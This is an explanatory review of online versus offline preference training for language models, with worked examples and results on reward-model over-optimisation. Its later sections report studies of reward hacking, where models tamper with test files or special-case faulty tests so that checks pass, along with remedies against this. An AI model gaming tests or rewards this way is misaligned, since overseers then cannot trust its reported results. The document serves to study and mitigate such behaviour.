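Offline DPO achieved between 24 and 46 percent of online DPO's gain, depending on the test and the judge. On AlpacaEval, online DPO raised the score by 56 points with GPT-4 as the judge but by 31 with GPT-4o, so some of the improvement probably reflects one judge's preferences.

This is strong evidence for refreshing the data, because the loss, the starting model and the prompts were the same. The offline responses also came from the starting model, so they matched the policy better than human answers would have. But new rounds of generation provide more responses as well as newer ones. The chat runs made 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts, so they had to reuse prompts. The online run generated new answers each time, while the offline run had only its stored ones. A larger stored dataset might have closed part of the gap.

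Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, made a similar comparison at Google DeepMind with a different loss for pairs, called IPO:

IPO loss = ( log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) − m )²

The constant m is a target for the gap between the two log-ratios. Widening this gap always lowers the DPO loss, but IPO penalises a gap wider than m. Tang and colleagues used four datasets of human preferences, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policy was trained on the stored pairs. The online policy generated its own pairs, and a preference model trained on the same stored pairs chose the winners.

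A policy can earn more reward simply by moving further from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence from the supervised model. They used a separate "golden" preference model in place of human judges to measure how often each policy's answers beat those of a fixed baseline. At a given divergence, policies trained online generally had a higher win rate than those trained offline, and the best online result was higher on all four tasks. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and chat.

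The tuning favoured the offline method, because Tang and colleagues pooled its results over many settings but used a single fixed setting for online training. However, they did not match the compute, and an online run uses more, so the result doesn't show which method is better for a fixed number of GPU hours.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also reports results for both offline and online DPO. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4-Turbo preferred to the reference model's.

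| Training | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Online DPO | 78.5 | 89.8 | 83.6 |

These differences are less informative because humans labelled the offline pairs and another language model labelled the online pairs. A language model also judged the results, and it may share some preferences with the one that supplied the labels. On helpfulness, the online model's answers averaged 654 characters and the offline model's 275, so length may also have contributed to the difference.

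### Why fresh responses help

Online training's advantage over offline training is less obvious for language models than for games. A player who tries a new move in a game learns its true score, but scoring a new response with a reward model adds no human judgment, because the reward model has learned only from stored human comparisons. Tang and colleagues point out that their online and offline methods learned from the same human preferences, so online training might have had little advantage if the quality of the reward signal were the main limit.

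The new responses do change which comparisons the policy learns from. In the four-response example, suppose a developer samples pairs of responses from the reference model and discards pairs of identical responses. Of the remaining pairs, 66 percent compare A with B, and fewer than 4 percent include D. Suppose training then raises D's probability to 15 percent and changes those of A, B and C to 20, 40 and 25 percent. If the developer samples pairs from this policy in the same way, 36 percent include D. Pairs comparing C with D, the two best responses, increase from 0.3 percent to 10 percent. The offline policy continues to learn mostly that B is better than A, while the online policy learns more from comparisons between good responses.

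Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | What Tang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Online data cover a wider range of responses | Coverage did not convincingly explain the gap |
| The stored responses are too poor | Response quality alone did not convincingly explain the gap |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Offline policies were better at this than online policies, but wrote worse responses |
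| The gap is specific to losses that compare pairs | The gap generally remained with other losses |
| Larger policies would not have the problem | The gap remained as the policy grew |

The result for other losses is the most relevant to FA and RWR. Tang and colleagues found that online data generally still helped with a loss closer to supervised fine-tuning, but they caution that the cause may differ between losses.

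They also used trained policies as classifiers, computing log(π/π_ref) for two responses and choosing the one with the higher value. Offline training improved this classification on the stored pairs. More surprisingly, there was little correlation between how well a policy classified pairs and how well it wrote.

A policy can rank responses correctly and still rarely write the good ones. Suppose training changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D from 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.48, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.04. The ratios to the reference model are 0.8, 1, 2 and 4, so the policy orders all six pairs correctly, but its mean reward is 0.34. Another policy might write A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.01, 0.04, 0.90 and 0.05. It gets one pair wrong, because C's ratio is 10 and D's is 5, but its mean reward is 2.03. The stored pairs mostly measure whether a policy ranks B above A, which it can do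 without giving C or D much probability.

If the policy often writes a bad response during online training, that response also appears often in the data, so training can correct it. Tang and colleagues attribute the better writing to this constant shift in the data. Their explanation also fits Lanchantin and colleagues' results at s = 100, where the responses were up to 99 updates old but kept changing with the policy. We can't tell from this explanation how old responses can get before they stop helping, and Lanchantin and colleagues tested nothing between refreshing every 100 updates and never refreshing.

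Tang and colleagues did reliably improve offline training in their experiments by generating the stored responses from a distribution close to the starting policy. This suggests sampling responses for FA or RWR from the supervised model instead of collecting them from unrelated sources. A much stronger source can still be the better choice, as when Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B on LLaMA-7B's responses.

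Tang and colleagues used public datasets and models that were not state of the art, which limits how far their explanation generalises. They also did not test PPO, because its loss is designed for fresh samples and it is unclear how to optimise that loss on stored ones.

### Different losses on fresh mathematics answers

If fresh data explained all of PPO's advantage, repeated filtering would do just as well. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, switching from offline to online DPO changed the NuminaMath score by 3.2 points, while switching from online DPO to GRPO, also with fresh responses, changed it by 0.8. This suggests that fresh data mattered more than the choice between those two algorithms. But both lower the probability of bad responses, so the comparison doesn't show how well a loss that only raises the probability of good responses, like the one used in filtering, would do.

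Xiong and colleagues compared filtering with PPO and other methods by training two models on mathematics problems, using answers sampled from the current policy. In RAFT, which is repeated filtering, the policy wrote four answers per problem and trained on the correct ones. RAFT++ used the same filter but added PPO's probability ratio and clip. REINFORCE was a policy gradient method without a critic or baseline, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. The scores are averages over three benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

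| Method | Trains on incorrect answers? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT came within 0.2 points of PPO on the Qwen model and within 1 point on the LLaMA model. It achieved 88 percent of GRPO's gain on Qwen and 84 percent on LLaMA, although it never learned directly from a wrong answer. Adding the ratio and clip raised these figures to 99 and 95 percent.

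RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO then overtook it. Xiong and colleagues connect the slowdown to falling entropy. Entropy is the average of −log π(y | x) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero for a policy that always gives the same answer. In the four-response example, the reference model has an entropy of 0.93 nats, and an exact filter at t = 0 lowers it to 0.64.

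Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO in both models, and the policy tried fewer new approaches. To test this explanation, Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.28 for the LLaMA model, as DAPO does. Entropy became more stable, and RAFT++ did better later in training. Some of the loss of variety therefore comes from the clip limit, although training only on correct answers is probably the main cause.

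Learning from wrong answers did not always help. REINFORCE scored below RAFT on the LLaMA model. Its reward rose significantly when Xiong and colleagues removed the prompts on which all four answers were wrong. Training on such a prompt makes all four answers less likely without showing the policy a better one. Removing the prompts with only correct answers made little difference. Removing both kinds produced averages of 56.4 and 28.5, about the same as GRPO.

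Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO does well mainly because it ignores prompts where every answer gets the same reward, but something else in the setup seems to contribute too. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward also gives these prompts an advantage of zero, yet REINFORCE with this change alone did not improve and moved further from the starting model. GRPO makes the same subtraction and then divides by the standard deviation, but Xiong and colleagues found that this division had little effect.

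Two features of this experiment favour filtering. A program marked each answer right or wrong, so the filter had no finer differences in score to discard, as it would with a reward model's continuous scores. The starting model also had to be able to solve the problems sometimes, or RAFT would have had no correct answers to train on.

### Fresh responses and graded rewards

*Direct Advantage Regression* compares weighted regression, filtering and policy gradients with graded scores. The method it introduces, DAR, is an online form of advantage-weighted regression for language models. In each round the current policy, π_k, writes several responses to each prompt, and DAR multiplies the supervised loss of each response by

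weight = (π_ref(y | x)/π_k(y | x))^(α/(α+β)) · exp( A(x, y)/(α+β) )

A is a response's reward minus the average reward of the responses to the same prompt. The first factor reduces the weight of a response that has become more likely than it was under the reference model. α sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy.

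He and colleagues derive the weight by maximising the expected advantage minus these two KL penalties. An exact fit to one round's responses gives

π_k+1(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(α/(α+β)) · π_k(y | x)^(β/(α+β)) · exp( A(x, y)/(α+β) )

If training starts from the reference model, repeating this update gives, after k rounds,

π_k(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( (1 − bᵏ) · r(x, y)/α ), where b = β/(α+β)

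Because b is less than 1, bᵏ shrinks towards zero, and the policy approaches the KL-penalised optimum for temperature α. With plain online RWR, the policy eventually produces only the top-scoring response. In the four-response example with α = β = 1, the effective temperature is 2 in the first round, 1.33 in the second and 1.14 in the third. The mean reward approaches 1.83, the value for π_opt at a temperature of 1. The term for the reference model determines which policy training approaches, and the term for the previous policy controls how quickly it does so.

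He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B for the same three tasks, using scores from the larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct. They compared DAR with repeated best-of-4 filtering, PPO and RLOO. RLOO is a policy gradient method that has no critic and instead compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4-Turbo preferred to the reference model's, with the average length in characters in brackets.

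| Method | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.9 (146) | 72.9 (185) | 82.2 (29) |
| RLOO | 80.2 (162) | 88.3 (378) | 84.6 (49) |
| Repeated best-of-4 | 98.1 (409) | 88.3 (502) | 84.4 (51) |
| DAR | 98.3 (250) | 92.7 (362) | 85.8 (51) |

Both supervised methods did at least as well as RLOO on helpfulness and almost exactly as well on harmlessness. They did much better on summarisation, but their summaries were much longer, and a judge may prefer longer summaries because they can include more details. The helpfulness result is better evidence for DAR, because its answers were slightly shorter than RLOO's and GPT-4-Turbo still preferred them more often.

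PPO's low scores are weak evidence about PPO in general. He and colleagues tried 16 combinations of learning rate and penalty for unfinished answers, all on the helpfulness data, and used the best combination for every task. They implemented the critic as an extra output of the policy network instead of a separate model. They call the PPO results suboptimal and refer readers to studies with more successful implementations.

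DAR's settings also made it much closer to a filter than its formula suggests. He et al. scaled the advantages to a standard deviation of 1, set α + β to 0.05 and capped the weights at 20. If we ignore the reference-model factor, a response reaches the cap when its advantage is 0.15 standard deviations above average. A response 0.15 standard deviations below average gets a weight of 0.05, or 1/400 of the cap. Only about 12 percent of responses would fall between these two points if the advantages followed a normal distribution. DAR therefore trained mostly on responses that were better than average for their prompt.

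DAR also differed from best-of-4 in that it could keep several good responses to a prompt instead of one, made four updates per batch instead of one, and penalised drift. We can't tell from this comparison which difference produced its higher scores. With only one response per prompt, DAR can't compare responses to the same prompt and becomes a form of reward-weighted regression, but it still came close to its best performance.

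In a second experiment, He and colleagues replaced the scores from a general language model with those of a reward model trained on human preferences, which is closer to how developers normally use these methods. They started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which scored 8.40 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several turns. Best-of-4 barely raised the score, to 8.42, while RLOO raised it to 8.50 and DAR to 8.53. The uncertainties for RLOO and DAR were about 0.07, so the experiment doesn't establish which of the two is better. They didn't run PPO in this experiment.

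### A result from image models

Repeated RWR did clearly worse than a policy gradient in Black and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. In separate tasks, they trained it to make images that compress into small files, that compress badly, or that score well on a model of human aesthetic ratings. Both methods sampled from the current model in each round, but the policy gradient reached a higher reward on all three tasks after the same number of reward evaluations.

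However, this result is weak evidence against RWR for language models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of many steps. The exact probability of each step can be computed, but that of the finished image can't. The policy gradient used these step probabilities, while RWR treated the image as a single action and had to replace its log-probability with a bound. RWR doesn't need this bound for a language model, which can compute the exact log-probability of a complete response.

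A second finding from the same experiments should carry over better. RWR did about equally well with exponential weights and with a reward threshold, and Black and colleagues preferred the threshold because it was simpler and needed fewer resources. This agrees with the DAR results, where a weighting that was almost a filter worked well. Finely graded weights seem to matter less when training repeatedly samples from the current policy, since each round is another chance to find and keep the best responses.

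Their work also suggests how online training can find responses that the starting model never wrote. The original model failed every time on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably never have helped, because no sample would have received a useful reward. The model improved on it after training on many other animals and activities together.

### When old responses are enough

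Offline training is still useful when some loss of quality is acceptable. Offline DPO nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score, from 27.3 to 53.2, with GPT-4 as the judge. In He and colleagues' experiments, its answers beat the reference model's in 67 to 81 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4-Turbo. Lu and colleagues' offline run also improved a strong mathematics model.

These successes may not carry over to FA and RWR, because DPO and Lu and colleagues' loss directly lower the probability of bad responses, which FA and RWR do only indirectly. No experiment covered here compares offline FA, online FA and PPO on the same model with the same prompts, reward and compute. The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who found that fresh data generally kept its advantage with losses closer to supervised fine-tuning.

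A developer can get most of the benefit of online training by refreshing the data occasionally. At s = 100, the machines that generate responses can produce enough for 100 updates in parallel before they need new weights, which reduces waiting and the copying of weights. Generating fewer responses would require reusing each one, and these experiments don't show how much reuse is safe.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested less frequent refreshing only with DPO, which can train on responses from any source. They kept GRPO fully on-policy and left out its ratio and clip, because they found no proof that GRPO's correction for old responses is valid when all tokens in a response share one advantage. A refresh every 100 updates may therefore be too infrequent for GRPO or PPO.

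### Filtering first, then learning online

Many developers combine the approaches by fine-tuning on selected responses and then training online. He and colleagues did this on a small scale. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they first fine-tuned the model on the responses that people preferred in the stored pairs, which is filtering by human choice instead of a reward threshold. They then used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference model for online training.

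DeepSeek used a longer sequence for R1. It fine-tuned a base model on a small set of long worked answers, then trained it online with GRPO. Next, it sampled answers from that model, kept the correct ones and used them, along with other data, to fine-tune the original base model, before a final stage of reinforcement learning. Filtering serves two purposes in this sequence. The first round of fine-tuning gives online training a better starting point, and the second uses an ordinary supervised dataset that captures what the model learned online.

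Fine-tuning on filtered answers first can make the online stage more efficient, because GRPO learns only from prompts where some answers succeed and others fail. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of four answers contains both outcomes with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. This probability is 19 percent at p = 0.05 and rises to 75 percent if fine-tuning raises p to 0.30.

Too much filtering can undo this benefit. At p = 0.95, the share of useful groups falls back to 19 percent, and the policy may have lost much of its variety. RAFT++ was ahead of GRPO early in training but behind it later, so the highest-scoring filtered model may not be the best one to train further. A developer deciding when to stop filtering would learn more from short online runs started at several checkpoints than from the checkpoints' scores.

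The online stage can also combine different sources of reward. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on batches that mixed mathematics problems scored by a program with chat prompts scored by the reward model. They also tried training on one kind and then the other. Training on both gave better average results across all tasks than training on either alone, and better chat results than training only on chat.

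## When the reward model is wrong

So far, the four-response example has treated D as the best response and a method as successful if it made D more common. Both judgements rely on the reward model's score of +4 for D, which could be wrong. Training over-optimises a reward model when the policy's average score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. Researchers also call this reward hacking, especially when the policy has learned a particular trick. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so a policy could raise its score just by apologising.

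### How each method meets the errors

FA and RWR use only the scores of a fixed set of responses, so a wrong score can affect training only if its response is in that set. If it is, the network may also apply what it learned to similar responses on other prompts. A sample of 50 responses from the reference model probably doesn't include D, in which case poor coverage, usually a limitation of offline training, prevents D's score from affecting the policy.

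In every round of PPO, the reward model scores new responses. Responses it scores too high become more common and keep being reinforced, while those it scores too low become rarer and soon drop out of the data, so the remaining errors are mostly overestimates. The policy also moves towards text unlike the responses in the human comparisons, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score it. Repeated filtering and repeated RWR have the same problems because they also sample from an updated policy.

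Testing the reward model on stored comparisons may not reveal such errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to accuracy on the responses that training will favor. Suppose the scores of A, B and C are right, but D is the worst response, with a true value of −3. The reward model correctly ranks 96 percent of pairs of different responses from the reference model, because few include D. After two rounds of RWR at β = 1, it correctly ranks only about 5 percent of such pairs from the new policy, because most include D.

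### One wrong score

The table gives the result of an exact fit for several rules when D's true value is −3.

| Rule | Probability of D | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.010 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Filter, score above 0 | 0.025 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| Filter, score above 1.5 | 0.100 | 2.20 | 1.50 |
| Filter, score above 3 | 1 | 4.00 | −3.00 |
| Best of 8 | 0.077 | 1.69 | 1.15 |
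| Best of 64 | 0.474 | 2.95 | −0.37 |
| RWR, β = 1.5 | 0.104 | 1.11 | 0.38 |
| RWR, β = 1 | 0.243 | 1.83 | 0.13 |
| RWR, two rounds at β = 1 | 0.805 | 3.54 | −2.09 |

Filtering at 0 does much better than RWR at β = 1 because it raises D's probability less. A filter that accepts 40 percent of responses can multiply the probability of any response by at most 1/0.4 = 2.5, however high that response scores. RWR multiplies D's probability by exp(4)/2.25, or about 24. PPO with a KL penalty at β = 1 has the same target as one round of RWR, so with exact optimisation it would also reach a true value of 0.13. Without the penalty, the model would end up producing only D.

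Capping the weights has a similar effect to filtering. Peng and colleagues' cap of 20 made the policy worse when D was good, but here it raises the true value of RWR at β = 1 from 0.13 to 0.70.

In this example, filtering is safer only when it is mild. A threshold of 3 accepts only D, and best-of-64 selects D almost half the time. Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by up to n, so a large n can make rare errors much more common.

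The result also depends on which score is wrong. Suppose D really is worth 4, but B, which scores 1, has a true value of −3. Filtering at 0 then lowers the true mean from −1.28 to −1.70, because three quarters of the accepted responses are Bs, whereas RWR at β = 1 raises it to 0.38. A filter limits the damage from a rare bad response with a very high score, but not from a common bad response that narrowly passes.

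### Best-of-n and PPO in 2022

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To measure true quality, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and measured how the gold score changed. Most PPO experiments had no KL penalty. Best-of-n selected responses without fine-tuning the policy on them.

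In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and b shrinks as the proxy gets larger. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and PPO at d = exp(a/b − 1). If these formulas still hold well past the peak, best-of-n loses its whole gain at 4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and PPO at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

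PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. Best-of-n draws every sample from the initial policy, so its divergence grows roughly with log n. Each PPO step starts where the last one ended, and PPO's divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods have optimised. When they compared policies by proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score peaked higher. So the experiment does not show that online reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to over-optimisation than selection is.

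They also interpret their results using four categories of failure that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed for Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The categories are regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the simplest example of regressional failure, the score equals the true value plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, each extra point of score brings on average

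Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

points of true value. With equal variances, half of each extra point is real. Selection then disappoints, but it never makes the responses worse. For quality to fall, something else has to go wrong, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, in which the policy's responses lie outside the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Causal failure occurs when the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it, and Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional failure. In adversarial failure, the policy actively manipulates the proxy, but they considered their models too weak for that.

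### What later studies changed

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made the proxy more robust, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Allowing a divergence much beyond log M therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats.

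Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score grows with M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with M between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, while √M explained 80.3 percent. Plain log M explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern held for best-of-n and for weighting responses by exp(score/β), which is what an exact RWR fit would produce. They only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and trained no policies, so they did not test whether PPO follows the same law.

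Offline training can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods, and finds that Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fits the relation between KL divergence and win rate, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not solve the problem. FA and RWR may be less prone to over-optimisation because they don't directly lower the probability of rejected responses as DPO does, but using a fixed dataset doesn't rule it out.

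### When filtered data still teach hacking

A filter that relies on a flawed score also accepts responses that exploit the flaw. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using arithmetic puzzles in which a model could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files used to test its answer. The training reward depended only on whether the test passed. They collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed, of which about 1.2 percent were hacks. The filter rejected so few answers that it could hardly increase the share of hacks.

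After fine-tuning on these answers, the models hardly ever hacked. GRPO then made hacking more common, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in 96 percent of its answers. The same model did not learn to hack when it was trained with GRPO without the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on filtered answers before online training, a common sequence, can therefore turn a few errors into the policy's usual behaviour, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked even after the same fine-tuning and GRPO. Two of the eight models that went straight to GRPO learned to hack without any examples.

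When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout GRPO. But removing every hack may not be enough if the prompts also change. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the faulty case as an exception. With a system prompt encouraging this, the model did it 28 percent of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, removed any remaining hacks with the help of a judge model and checked the data by hand, which left 146 examples.

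After fine-tuning on these honest solutions without the system prompt, GPT-4o-mini hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. Keeping the system prompt during training reduced hacking. The increase therefore depended on the change of prompt, and filtering on its own worked as intended.

The likely cause is the reasoning before each solution. The filter checked only the final program, which was honest, but the reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the examples and included a stated intention to pass them in 32 percent. Training without the system prompt taught the model to think about passing tests unprompted. Azarbal and colleagues did not test this explanation by training on the programs alone.

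Training other models on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Every model still hacked more than it did after training with the prompt left in. The experiment covers only one small dataset and a multiple-choice variant of it, and Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. Still, the result is a reason for developers who filter by outcome to use the same prompt for generation and training, or to check the reasoning as well.

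### Remedies

| Remedy | New responses from the policy? | New judgments of quality? |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, or a larger β in RWR | Not necessarily | Only to choose β |
| Early stopping | A small sample for evaluation | Yes |
| Several reward models | No | No |
| Removing hacks from the dataset | No | Yes, once per stored response |
| Retraining the reward model | Yes, repeatedly | Usually |

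A KL penalty limits how far the policy can follow a wrong score, but it limits useful drift as well as harmful drift. In the example with D overrated, RWR gives the highest true value at a β of about 1.5, because a smaller β produces too many Ds and a larger one leaves too many As. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty let PPO reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty worked like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

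Early stopping requires an estimate of true quality that does not come from the reward model used in training. A developer can have people or a stronger judge model compare responses from several checkpoints, then keep the best checkpoint. This also works for offline training, because the developer uses the new responses only for evaluation. With FA, the developer can choose the threshold in the same way.

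*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests using several reward models with both best-of-n and PPO. One way to combine their scores is to take the lowest. If three reward models give D scores of 4, −2 and −3, the lowest is −3, so even a filter with a threshold of 0 rejects D. This fails if all three make the same mistake, which is a real risk because reward models are substantially correlated, as Gao and colleagues note. Each model has to score the dataset only once in offline training, but has to score every new response in PPO.

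A developer can also look for hacks directly. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes sampling answers, keeping the correct ones and using a detector to discard those that seem to exploit a loophole. Fine-tuning on the rest reduced hacking and improved true performance. Khalifa and colleagues compared removing hacks in advance with reducing the reward whenever GRPO produced one. Both worked, but removing hacks in advance led to the highest true accuracy, about 78 percent. Removal requires a reliable check of each stored answer, while the penalty requires a detector that runs throughout online training. Stricter instructions in the prompt also reduced hacking but badly damaged the model's ability to solve the puzzles.

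Of the remedies, retraining the reward model most clearly depends on online data. In the example, fewer than 4 percent of pairs from the reference model include D, compared with 52 percent of pairs from the policy after one round of RWR at β = 1, so people comparing the newer policy's responses would soon notice the error. With D's score corrected to −3, RWR from the reference model would reach a true value of 1.13 instead of 0.13.

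Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit of retraining. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The first retraining adds 0.69 · b · d, but going from eight stages to nine adds only 0.12 · b · d. These figures assume that a and b stay the same in every stage and that distances can be added across stages. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also reports that over-optimisation tends to decrease from one round to the next, while the improvements in performance get smaller. Restarting from the base policy each round was reliable but limited how much the policy could improve. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

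Offline and online training can call for opposite treatments of responses whose reward is uncertain. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) proposes an offline objective that discourages the policy from writing responses unlike those in the data. Its online objective seems to encourage such responses, presumably because new judgments can correct the reward of an overrated response. Collecting those judgments adds to the cost of training.

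Some recent methods update the reward model during training without waiting for new human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes adapting the reward model to changes in the policy's internal states. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that splits the policy's new responses into positive and negative examples using the reward model's own scores, then trains the reward model on them. This may keep the reward model up to date with the policy's current style, but an overrated response such as D would probably count as a positive example, and training on it would reinforce the error.
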